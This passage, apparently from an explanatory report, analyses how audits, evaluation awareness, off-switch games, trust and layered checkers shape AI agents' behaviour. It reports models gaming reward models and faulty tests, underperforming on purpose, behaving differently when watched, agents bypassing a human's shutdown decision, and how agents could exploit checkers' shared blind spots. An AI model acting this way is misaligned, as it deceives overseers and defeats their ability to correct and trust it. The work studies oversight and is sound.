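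What counted as rent depended on what the reward model rewarded. Models trained against one reward model invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of probes. Models trained against another left 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered. Neither reward model could check facts, but the first gave higher scores to confident specifics and the second to a show of diligence. Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion also carried rent, but it didn't become more common, because neither reward model gave it extra reward.

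For the audit experiment, an answer that escaped an audit received its usual score. An audited answer received the gold score minus a fine:

$$R = z_g - F \cdot \max(0, \rho - \tau)$$

Here $z_g$ is the gold score, $\rho$ is the rent, $\tau$ is a tolerance and $F$ is the fine per unit of rent above $\tau$. Wang and colleagues set the tolerance so that a tenth of the starting model's answers exceeded it. They varied the audit rate and the fine while keeping their product at 1.

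The audits put the gold score into the training, so separate AI judges measured the main outcome by comparing the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts. The last column below gives the share of the improvement in the training score that the gold score didn't support.

| Audit rate | Fine per unit | Trained model preferred | Unsupported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% | 41% |
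| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |

The fitted gain is 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Wang and colleagues decided before the experiment that an interval entirely within 3 points of zero would be consistent with Becker, and that a clearly positive slope would be evidence against equal deterrence. By that rule, the result is evidence against equal deterrence. Risk aversion can't explain it, because rare large fines should deter a risk-averse agent more than frequent small ones.

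They attribute this to how the models learned. Each training step used 512 answers, so at a 2% audit rate only about ten were audited and, at first, perhaps one was fined. That fine was so large that a few answers dominated the update. The worst score relative to other answers to the same prompt was −28.7 at the 2% rate, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. A model that calculated its expected fine would have treated the three schedules alike, but these models learned only from sampled fines.

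However, Becker's prediction concerns the offence, which here is rent (the unsupported improvement). The 2% audits halved rent, matching the 5% audits to within a percentage point, but they did not make the judges rate the answers much higher. The result is therefore narrower than "rare severe audits don't deter". Comparing rent is also imperfect, since the audits partly trained the models on the gold score, but it is closer to what Becker's model is about.

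More frequent audits also mean more training on the gold score, whatever the fine. The condition without a fine, in the last row, was meant to measure this effect, and it raised the preference rate by only 1.4 points at a 5% audit rate. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gain to deterrence, but they didn't run this control at a 20% audit rate. When the gold score replaced the training score for every answer, with no fine, the judges preferred the trained model 75.7% of the time. A straight line between the two results without fines, on the logarithmic scale used for the slope, gives about 71.6% at a 20% rate. That is as high as the result with fines, so the small fines may have added little at that rate.

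Wang and colleagues also tried auditing suspicious answers, meaning any that the main reward model scored much higher than a reward model from another family did. The judges preferred the resulting model 73.1% of the time, but the share of answers audited grew from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the model changed. Per audit, these audits did about as well as random ones.

An agent that learns can learn to stay just below a fixed audit trigger. Taxpayers, for example, often report incomes just below the point where a higher rate starts, which economists call bunching. Under the targeted audits, there were 3.7% more answers just below the trigger than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The difference is in the expected direction, but its 95% interval runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so it could be chance. The rising audit rate also shows that the model didn't evade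 the audits on any large scale.

All the audit runs used the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and the same reward model, with three runs per audit schedule. The three runs at the 5% rate varied by about 2 points, and most of the gain came between 2% and 5%. The direction of the effect seems plausible for any agent that learns from noisy samples, but these runs don't justify applying the figure of 4 points per tenfold increase to larger models.

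### Believing that someone is watching

An agent's choices depend on how likely it thinks detection is. If the migration agent, at noise 1 and with a penalty of 12, thinks the chance of detection is 0.5 during a test and 0.1 in real work, it takes the shortcut in 4.7% of tests and 86% of real tasks. Several recent studies have measured whether language models behave differently when something suggests they are being watched.

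The clearest effect on cheating comes from *Truthgate*. Its tasks ask a coding agent to write a function, but one of the visible tests contradicts the description, so the agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks, each time by writing a special case to satisfy the faulty test. The experimenter then added one sentence to the instructions and ran the same 60 tasks again:

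| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

The agent still passed almost all of the ordinary tasks. In a repeat test, it cheated 6 times with the recording notice and 24 times in a fresh baseline. The size of the effect is surprising because none of the sentences mentioned a penalty, and in the experiments on explanations, models had responded only weakly to a description of an audit without its payoffs.

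The sentences changed behaviour, but not necessarily by making the agent expect to be caught. The most effective one didn't mention an observer. A notice about a reviewer may work partly by reminding the agent that special-casing is wrong, and an instruction not to special-case may also lead the agent to expect that someone will look for it.

In a further test, the agent was given a second command tool and told, falsely, that nobody recorded or reviewed what happened there. If fear of being recorded had been holding the agent back, it might have used this tool to cheat. The agent cheated on 4 tasks, but never through the "private" tool. However, the special case would still have been visible in the submitted code, so an agent that expected a review had little reason to think the tool would hide its cheating. The test could have detected a full return to the baseline, but it had only a 41%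 chance of detecting a return half that size.

Announcing a review can also make behaviour worse. According to *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a draft analysis of 32,170 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when told that safety researchers would review its response. The model qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. Perhaps Claude took the announcement to mean that the request was harmless research and qwen3-235B took it as a warning, but we can't tell from the refusal rates.

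### Stated beliefs and what they cause

Researchers often measure test awareness by counting how often a model's output mentions that it might be in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives rates of 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found rates near zero for most open-weight models in scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. A low rate may mean that the model doesn't believe it might be in a test, or that it has this belief but doesn't mention it. On the prompts that produced the difference in the Opus and qwen3 comparison, neither model's reasoning mentioned the evaluation.

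Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open-weight models for the belief that they are being evaluated. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator, and took the average difference as a direction. At each model's best layer, this direction could be used to tell a randomly chosen benchmark question from a randomly chosen ordinary conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

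At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of test awareness, and answers to prompts with a stronger internal signal were hardly more likely to show it. The rank correlation between signal strength and stated awareness stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. The signal may not amount to a belief, since benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed Qwen3-8B and two Olmo3 models towards the test-like end of the direction, the models' answers mentioned testing more often, so the signal has some connection with their output.

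A stated belief may accompany a choice without causing it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested this by replacing the model's reasoning about the evaluation with ordinary reasoning and checking whether its answers improved. In 2,402 of 2,419 cases, the model had stated its reasons for underperforming, and removing them restored the correct answer. This is good evidence that the stated reasoning affected the answers in those cases. But the scenarios were built to induce such reasoning, so the figure doesn't show how often it affects answers elsewhere.

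Simple comparisons can also mislead about the direction of the effect. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, gave three reasoning models harmful requests that mentioned either realistic or obviously fake websites. QwQ-32B carried out the request 16% of the time after passages of reasoning that showed awareness of a test, and 39% of the time after passages that didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem think this gap arose because the second group contained milder requests, which the model would have been more willing to carry out anyway, and not because awareness made the model safer.

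To isolate the effect, the study edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the internal signal. On one set of harmful requests, these edits raised Qwen3-32B's stated awareness from 13% to 64% or lowered it to 0%. Making Qwen3 less aware doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks that involved realistic data. Making some of the models more aware also increased their harmful behaviour. A safety test could therefore make one model look safer than it is in use and another look more dangerous.

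Editing a signal may change more than one belief. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes two thoughts that Qwen3-32B expresses: that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, and that the user is testing its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it expressed the first thought than when it expressed the second. We should expect this from an agent that responds to incentives, because knowing that someone is watching doesn't tell it what the observer wants.

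Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried the method on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests than in real use. The model added type hints, optional notes about the kind of data a program handles, mainly when it seemed to be under evaluation. When they suppressed the internal signal, the model behaved in tests as it did in deployment, even though they had extracted the signal before the training. Steering is therefore a promising check on test results, but a model that learned on its own to behave well in tests might rely on cues that this signal doesn't capture.

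## Trust and layers of verification

Most of the checks discussed so far could only lower the agent's payoff. But an agent that wants what the company wants may do better with a supervisor who can stop it, because the supervisor may save it from a mistake. How much the agent defers depends on how much it trusts the supervisor's judgement. The supervisor's trust in the agent is its willingness to check the agent less. When several checkers share the work, each must also decide how much to rely on the others.

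### The off-switch game

Suppose the migration agent has copied all the records and is considering deleting the old database. It wants whatever is best for the company, but it isn't sure what that is. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the deletion would be worth 10, and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10 because somebody still needs the old records. If it deletes the database at once, the expected payoff is

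$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

The agent could instead propose the deletion and let a human approve or stop it. If she knows what the company needs and never makes a mistake, she approves the good deletions and stops the bad ones, which are then worth 0. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the general version of this example, in which a robot can disable its off switch and act, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. The paper proves that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information about the action, and that information is worth 4 in this example.

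The result depends on why the human presses the switch. If she pressed it at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 (half of 2), and the agent would do better to disable the switch, because a random stop is just another block. The agent leaves the switch enabled only if it expects people to press it mainly when the action is bad. Unlike the learners that ignored interruptions, this agent fully accounts for the switch and still leaves it enabled.

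Now suppose that the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the deletion is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

and it beats acting as long as $e$ is below 0.4. More generally, if the agent is at least 50% confident that the deletion is good, it defers when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Agent's confidence that the deletion is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | The agent defers if the human errs less than |
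|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never strictly better |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the human as a rational player whose goals vary at random, so an "error" can come from her goals rather than from a slip. The agent's decision depends on the chance that her answer is wrong, whatever the reason.

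People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the logit formula, where $\beta$ is the human's noise. In the deletion example, her error rate reaches 40% at a noise of about 25. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold for an agent whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It defers if

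$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

A normal belief with the example's mean of 2 and variance of 96 gives a limit of 24, so the shape of the belief makes little difference here. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, in another version of the game, a robot facing a human who isn't fully rational leaves its switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a designer keeps the agent very unsure of itself for this reason, the agent becomes less useful, because it stops acting on good evidence about what people want. The loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from. The researchers recommend uncertainty that matches the evidence.

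### Agents that are confidently wrong

An agent that learns from the human's answers becomes more confident, so it tolerates fewer errors from her. This is a serious problem when the agent is confident but wrong. When its confidence is justified, the loss is small, because even a perfect supervisor adds only 0.1 to the expected payoff if the agent is 99% confident.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a coding error makes an agent ignore shutdown instructions. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general model behind the off-switch game, a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. In the example, a risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe one is always worth 1. One agent in ten has a sign error in its code and values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Nothing the human could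 tell this agent would make it prefer the safe action, so it takes the risky one and ignores any instruction to shut down. The 5% of cases that end in −50 lower the average reward by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up.

If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any agent that took the risky one, which raises the average payoff to 0.9. The agent no longer chooses whether to allow shutdown, as it does in the off-switch game, which relies on an incentive. But a faulty agent will avoid the place where the command works if it finds a way around it. Rewarding agents for shutting down isn't a reliable fix either. A large reward makes agents without faults shut down too, and a reward that only compensates the agent for stopping fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit.

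In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks deference and access to the switch above the task reward instead of deriving deference from uncertainty. Nayebi claims to prove that the resulting agents defer over many steps, even when they can't observe everything. The proof doesn't protect against a mistake in the code that scores deference, so Carey's worry about programming errors seems to apply here too.

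Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, object that uncertainty plays an ad hoc role in the off-switch argument, and that it isn't clear what kind of uncertainty an agent needs. As a partial answer, the calculation above suggests that the agent has to be unsure about something that the human knows better and that would change the agent's choice. Wright and Sparks would prefer an agent that reasons about which goals are worth pursuing. Such an agent might defer to a thoughtful supervisor, but it might also overrule one whose goals it judged bad.

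### More rounds, costs and other sources

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes other assumptions of the game. In one example, an agent has 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. It proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The agent can infer that the first action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to find out about the second, so it stays on. Letting the human answer "wait" solves this, because she can then reject one action without ending the game. If she instead tells the agent to shut down, it can infer that nothing it could do is worth staying on for.

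Asking also takes people's time. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5 in the deletion example, so the agent should ask only if the time it takes is worth less than 3. Freedman and Gleave point out that a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless. An agent that acts without asking when it has good reason to be sure may be closer to what people want, although it doesn't meet the strict definition of deference.

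The agent may also have sources of information other than the human. If it can search the company's email and learn for certain whether anyone needs the old records, deciding for itself after the search is worth 6, which is as good as deferring to a perfect human and better than deferring to one who errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the lack of alternative sources as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

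### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's main example, an agent has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

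| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the human must decide based only on the version. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she stops it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The two do better if the agent runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. When the agent waits, the human still stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, but she no longer stops legacy code on version 1.0, where it works. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest they can reach. Under the best plan, then, the agent bypasses the human when it has legacy code, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its payoff.

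If the agent could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that either side can safely make all the decisions if it knows everything relevant that the other side knows, or if the other side can pass on everything it has observed.

Smaller improvements in information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always waits if the human can see only the first digit. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. A company that measured an agent's trust by how often it asked would conclude that the better information had made things worse. Garber and colleagues warn, though, that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what people care about, so they may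 not want the plan that maximises it.

When an agent asks only in certain cases, the question itself carries information, and the human has to use it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, this is worth 430 to the operator. If a bracket is failing, it is worth −840. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing, but the operator can't see this and thinks there is only a 30% chance of a hazard. On average, she expects

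$$0.7 \times 430 + 0.3 \times (-840) = 49$$

so she would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack falls. If she knew that the robot asked only when it had found a hazard, she would stop it. That understanding is worth 96 on average, even allowing for the robot's doubts about what the operator values. An agent that asks about everything would give her no such signal. The model leaves out the robot's option of simply stopping itself, which could prevent some of these accidents without a question.

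Deference can also break down when agents compete. In an illustration from Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for their humans and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what the other does, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system should therefore wait only if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one third. Each system would wait if the other were switched off, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

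### Trust as reduced monitoring

Paying a supervisor to approve every action is expensive, so the company may also want to know when it can stop checking. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as reduced monitoring, which an observer can measure from behaviour alone. This definition also separates trust from the cooperation it may or may not produce.

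Their model uses games in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $T$, and the cooperator gets $S$. The values of $T$ and $S$ determine the game:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, $T$ is above 1 and $S$ is below 0.
- In a snowdrift game, $T$ is above 1 and $S$ is between 0 and 1, so it is best to do the opposite of the other player.
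- In a stag hunt, $T$ is between 0 and 1 and $S$ is below 0, so it is best to do the same as the other player.

Finding out whether a partner cooperated has a cost. The players can follow five strategies:

| Strategy | How it plays | When it monitors |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | Always cooperates | Never |
| AllD | Always defects | Never |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | Every round |
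| TUC (trust-based cooperation) | Plays TFT until the partner has cooperated enough, then cooperates unless a check finds a defection, after which it plays TFT for good | Every round at first, then at random |
| TUD (trust-based defection) | Cooperates until the partner should trust it, then always defects | Only until it starts defecting |

In the main analysis, a game lasts 50 rounds on average, and each check on a partner reduces a player's payoff by 0.25. A TUC player trusts its partner after three good rounds and then checks 25% of the time. When two TUC players play each other, each loses an average of 0.07 per round to monitoring, compared with 0.25 for a TFT player. Perret and colleagues calculated how common each strategy would become in a population of 100 whose members tend to copy more successful players.

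TUC was common in all three games, even though the games included a strategy designed to exploit it. Adding TUC and TUD to the other three strategies raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at every monitoring cost studied. Adding them had little effect in the snowdrift game and did not seem to help in the stag hunt, where AllC players do well without monitoring anyone once cooperation is established.

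Trust helped more when players sometimes made the wrong move by accident, raising cooperation in all three games at error rates of up to 10%. TFT players retaliate after every mistake, and their partners may retaliate in turn, but TUC players overlook mistakes in rounds they don't check.

Too much trust can still lower cooperation. When TUC players checked 4% of rounds instead of 25%, cooperation rose in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt but fell in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because rarer checks let defectors exploit them for longer. Based on the payoff formulas, a TUD player in a 50-round game can exploit a TUC player for about 4 rounds on average with 25% checking, but for about 21 rounds with 4% checking.

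Perret and colleagues compare TUD to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. The comparison is apt, but TUC's success in the model doesn't show that a company can safely copy it. A player in the model gains at most 2 from a single defection, whereas one violation by an agent with database access might do far more damage than years of monitoring would cost. The model also fixes how quickly players come to trust each other, rules out regaining lost trust, and treats both sides as alike.

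### What future trust is worth

Trust gives an agent a reason to behave well if it values being trusted later. Suppose the migration agent gains 3 in each round it takes the shortcut, the company detects the shortcut with probability 0.5, and there is no fine. A trusted agent gets an extra 1 per round, perhaps because it doesn't have to wait for approvals. An agent that loses the company's trust never regains it, and the company then watches it too closely for the shortcut to be worth taking.

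Let $\delta$ be the agent's discount factor for each round. Trust in all later rounds is worth $\delta + \delta^2 + \dots = \delta/(1-\delta)$. The agent stays honest if the expected loss of this trust is at least as large as the gain:

$$0.5 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 3, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

We can also read $\delta$ as the probability that there will be another round. At 6/7, the relationship lasts seven rounds on average.

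The difficulty is that trust means checking less, which lowers the detection probability.

| Detection probability | Required discount factor | Average length of the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6/7 | 7 rounds |
| 0.25 | 12/13 | 13 rounds |
| 0.1 | 30/31 | 31 rounds |

A company that rewards good behaviour by cutting its checks from 50% to 10% therefore needs the agent to care about a much longer future. It could instead keep the checks at 50% and show its trust by, for example, giving the agent more interesting data or faster approvals. A fine would also lower the required discount factor, to 2/3 if the fine is 4 and the detection probability is 0.5.

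False alarms weaken reputation, as they did fines, because even an honest agent may lose its trusted status. If the check flags 10% of honest rounds and catches 50% of shortcuts, the discount factor required for honesty rises from 6/7 to 30/31. At a false alarm rate of 12.5% or more, no agent that discounts the future will stay honest. A company with noisy checks therefore has good reason to let agents regain trust, or to require more than one flag before withdrawing it.

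### A known last round

If both sides know which round is the last, reputation can't deter a violation in that round, because no future trust is at stake. How far the problem spreads depends on whether the company plans ahead.

Suppose first that the company follows a fixed rule and trusts the agent until it detects a shortcut. The agent then avoids the shortcut until near the end, as it does when a shortcut could end the run. If it doesn't discount the future, it takes the shortcut only in the last two rounds, when the trust it risks losing is worth less than 6, the minimum needed to deter it.

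But a company that foresees the final shortcuts will withdraw its trust before the last round. The agent then has nothing to lose in the round before, so it takes the shortcut there, and the company withdraws its trust before that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the company never trusts the agent, however many rounds there are.

Perret and colleagues avoid this by making it uncertain whether there will be another round. A company might do the same by not telling the agent which job is its last, although an agent with a fixed token budget can tell when it is about to run out. The company could also hold back a payment until it has audited the final job. If the audit detects cheating with probability 0.5, a payment of 6 that the agent forfeits if caught is enough to offset the gain from cheating on that job. This works only if the agent cares about what happens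 after the job, and the same is true of any reputation that passes to later copies of the same model.

### Stacking checks

A company can use several checkers instead of one. Suppose two checkers each catch half of all shortcuts, and the company acts on a shortcut if either checker flags it. If the checkers fail independently, both miss a shortcut 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, so together they catch 75%.

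Now suppose both layers miss the same 20% of cases, for example because neither one logs a certain tool. To catch half of all shortcuts, each layer must catch 62.5% of the others. The share that gets past both is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.375^2 = 0.3125$$

so together they catch only 69%. Adding more layers with the same blind spot can never raise the total above 80%.

| Layers | Caught if failures are independent | Caught with a shared 20% blind spot |
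|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 76% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% |

These averages assume that the agent can't tell which cases the checkers will miss. Under that assumption, a detection probability of 69% is more than enough to deter the shortcut, since 25% is enough when the loss is 12. An agent that can recognise the missed cases faces a detection probability of 0 in them and 86% in the others. It takes the shortcut in the 20% of tasks that the checkers will miss and migrates carefully in the rest, so the checkers never catch it.

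Against such an agent, a weak checker that fails in different places can be more useful than another strong one of the same kind. A third layer that catches only 30% of shortcuts everywhere creates an expected loss of 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 inside the blind spot, enough to deter the agent from taking shortcuts there.

Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each of two independent layers flags 10% of careful migrations, together they flag 19%. The detection probability of 75% is slightly less than four times that false alarm rate. By the earlier condition, no penalty can therefore deter the shortcut without also deterring careful work.

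### Do AI checkers share blind spots?

Developers often use language models as judges of other models' work, and treat agreement among several judges as strong evidence. Recent measurements suggest that the judges make many of the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$k_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

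Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

For an agent looking for a gap in the checks, the number of cases that every judge gets wrong matters more than the average correlation between the judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. In about half of the 51 shared errors, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none, so the failures followed a pattern that an agent might be able to learn.

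Using judges from different companies may do little to make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly dependent among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. Perhaps accurate judges err mostly on the hardest cases, which are hard for all of them. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only if the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

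*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) examined 18 models from six families and found dependence both within and between families. Judges also tended to approve answers too readily when the dependence was stronger. This suggests that a company should avoid a checker that closely resembles the agent. In a test with three judges, giving less weight to the dependent ones produced more accurate verdicts than a majority vote. But these weights are based on past errors, so an agent that discovered a new shared blind spot could still exploit it.

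A single checker can also make the same mistake repeatedly. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studies training in which a verifier scores a group of answers to the same question. The verifier's errors seem to cluster, so that its scores for a group are all right or all wrong, although the study can't separate this from differences in how hard the questions are. Adding a verifier that fails on different questions to a majority vote would correct some of the groups, so the paper's claim that adding verifiers doesn't address the problem at all seems too strong. But checking more answers with the same verifier is much less informative than it would be if the errors were independent.

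### When one checker relaxes

The calculations so far assume that each layer works equally hard whether or not the other exists. Suppose the second checker relies on the first and catches only 10% of shortcuts instead of 50%. Together they catch

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.9 = 55\%$$

so the second layer adds only 5 percentage points. If the first checker also relaxes to 10% because it relies on the second, the total falls to 19%. That is much worse than a single checker that does its job, and with a loss of 12 it no longer deters the shortcut. Two independent checkers are worse than one that catches 50% whenever both fall below about 29%.

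Even a diligent auditor can have a reason to skip checks if another layer has checked first. In the inspection game, an audit paid off only if more than half of the tasks contained a violation. If 60 of 100 tasks contain one, an auditor working alone gains by checking. But if a first layer removes 30 of the tasks with violations, only 30 of the remaining 70 contain one, or 43%, and the second auditor does better by not checking.

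The measurements of AI judges show that judges share errors. They don't test whether a judge tries less hard because others are there, and a judge that doesn't know about the others can't rely on them. A company could check whether the second layer has become less careful by switching off the first for a random sample of tasks, without telling the second, and seeing what the second catches alone. It could also adapt Rahman's proposal and reward the second auditor for finding planted violations. In this example, planting more than 10 for every 100 original tasks would raise the share of violations above half and make auditing worthwhile again.
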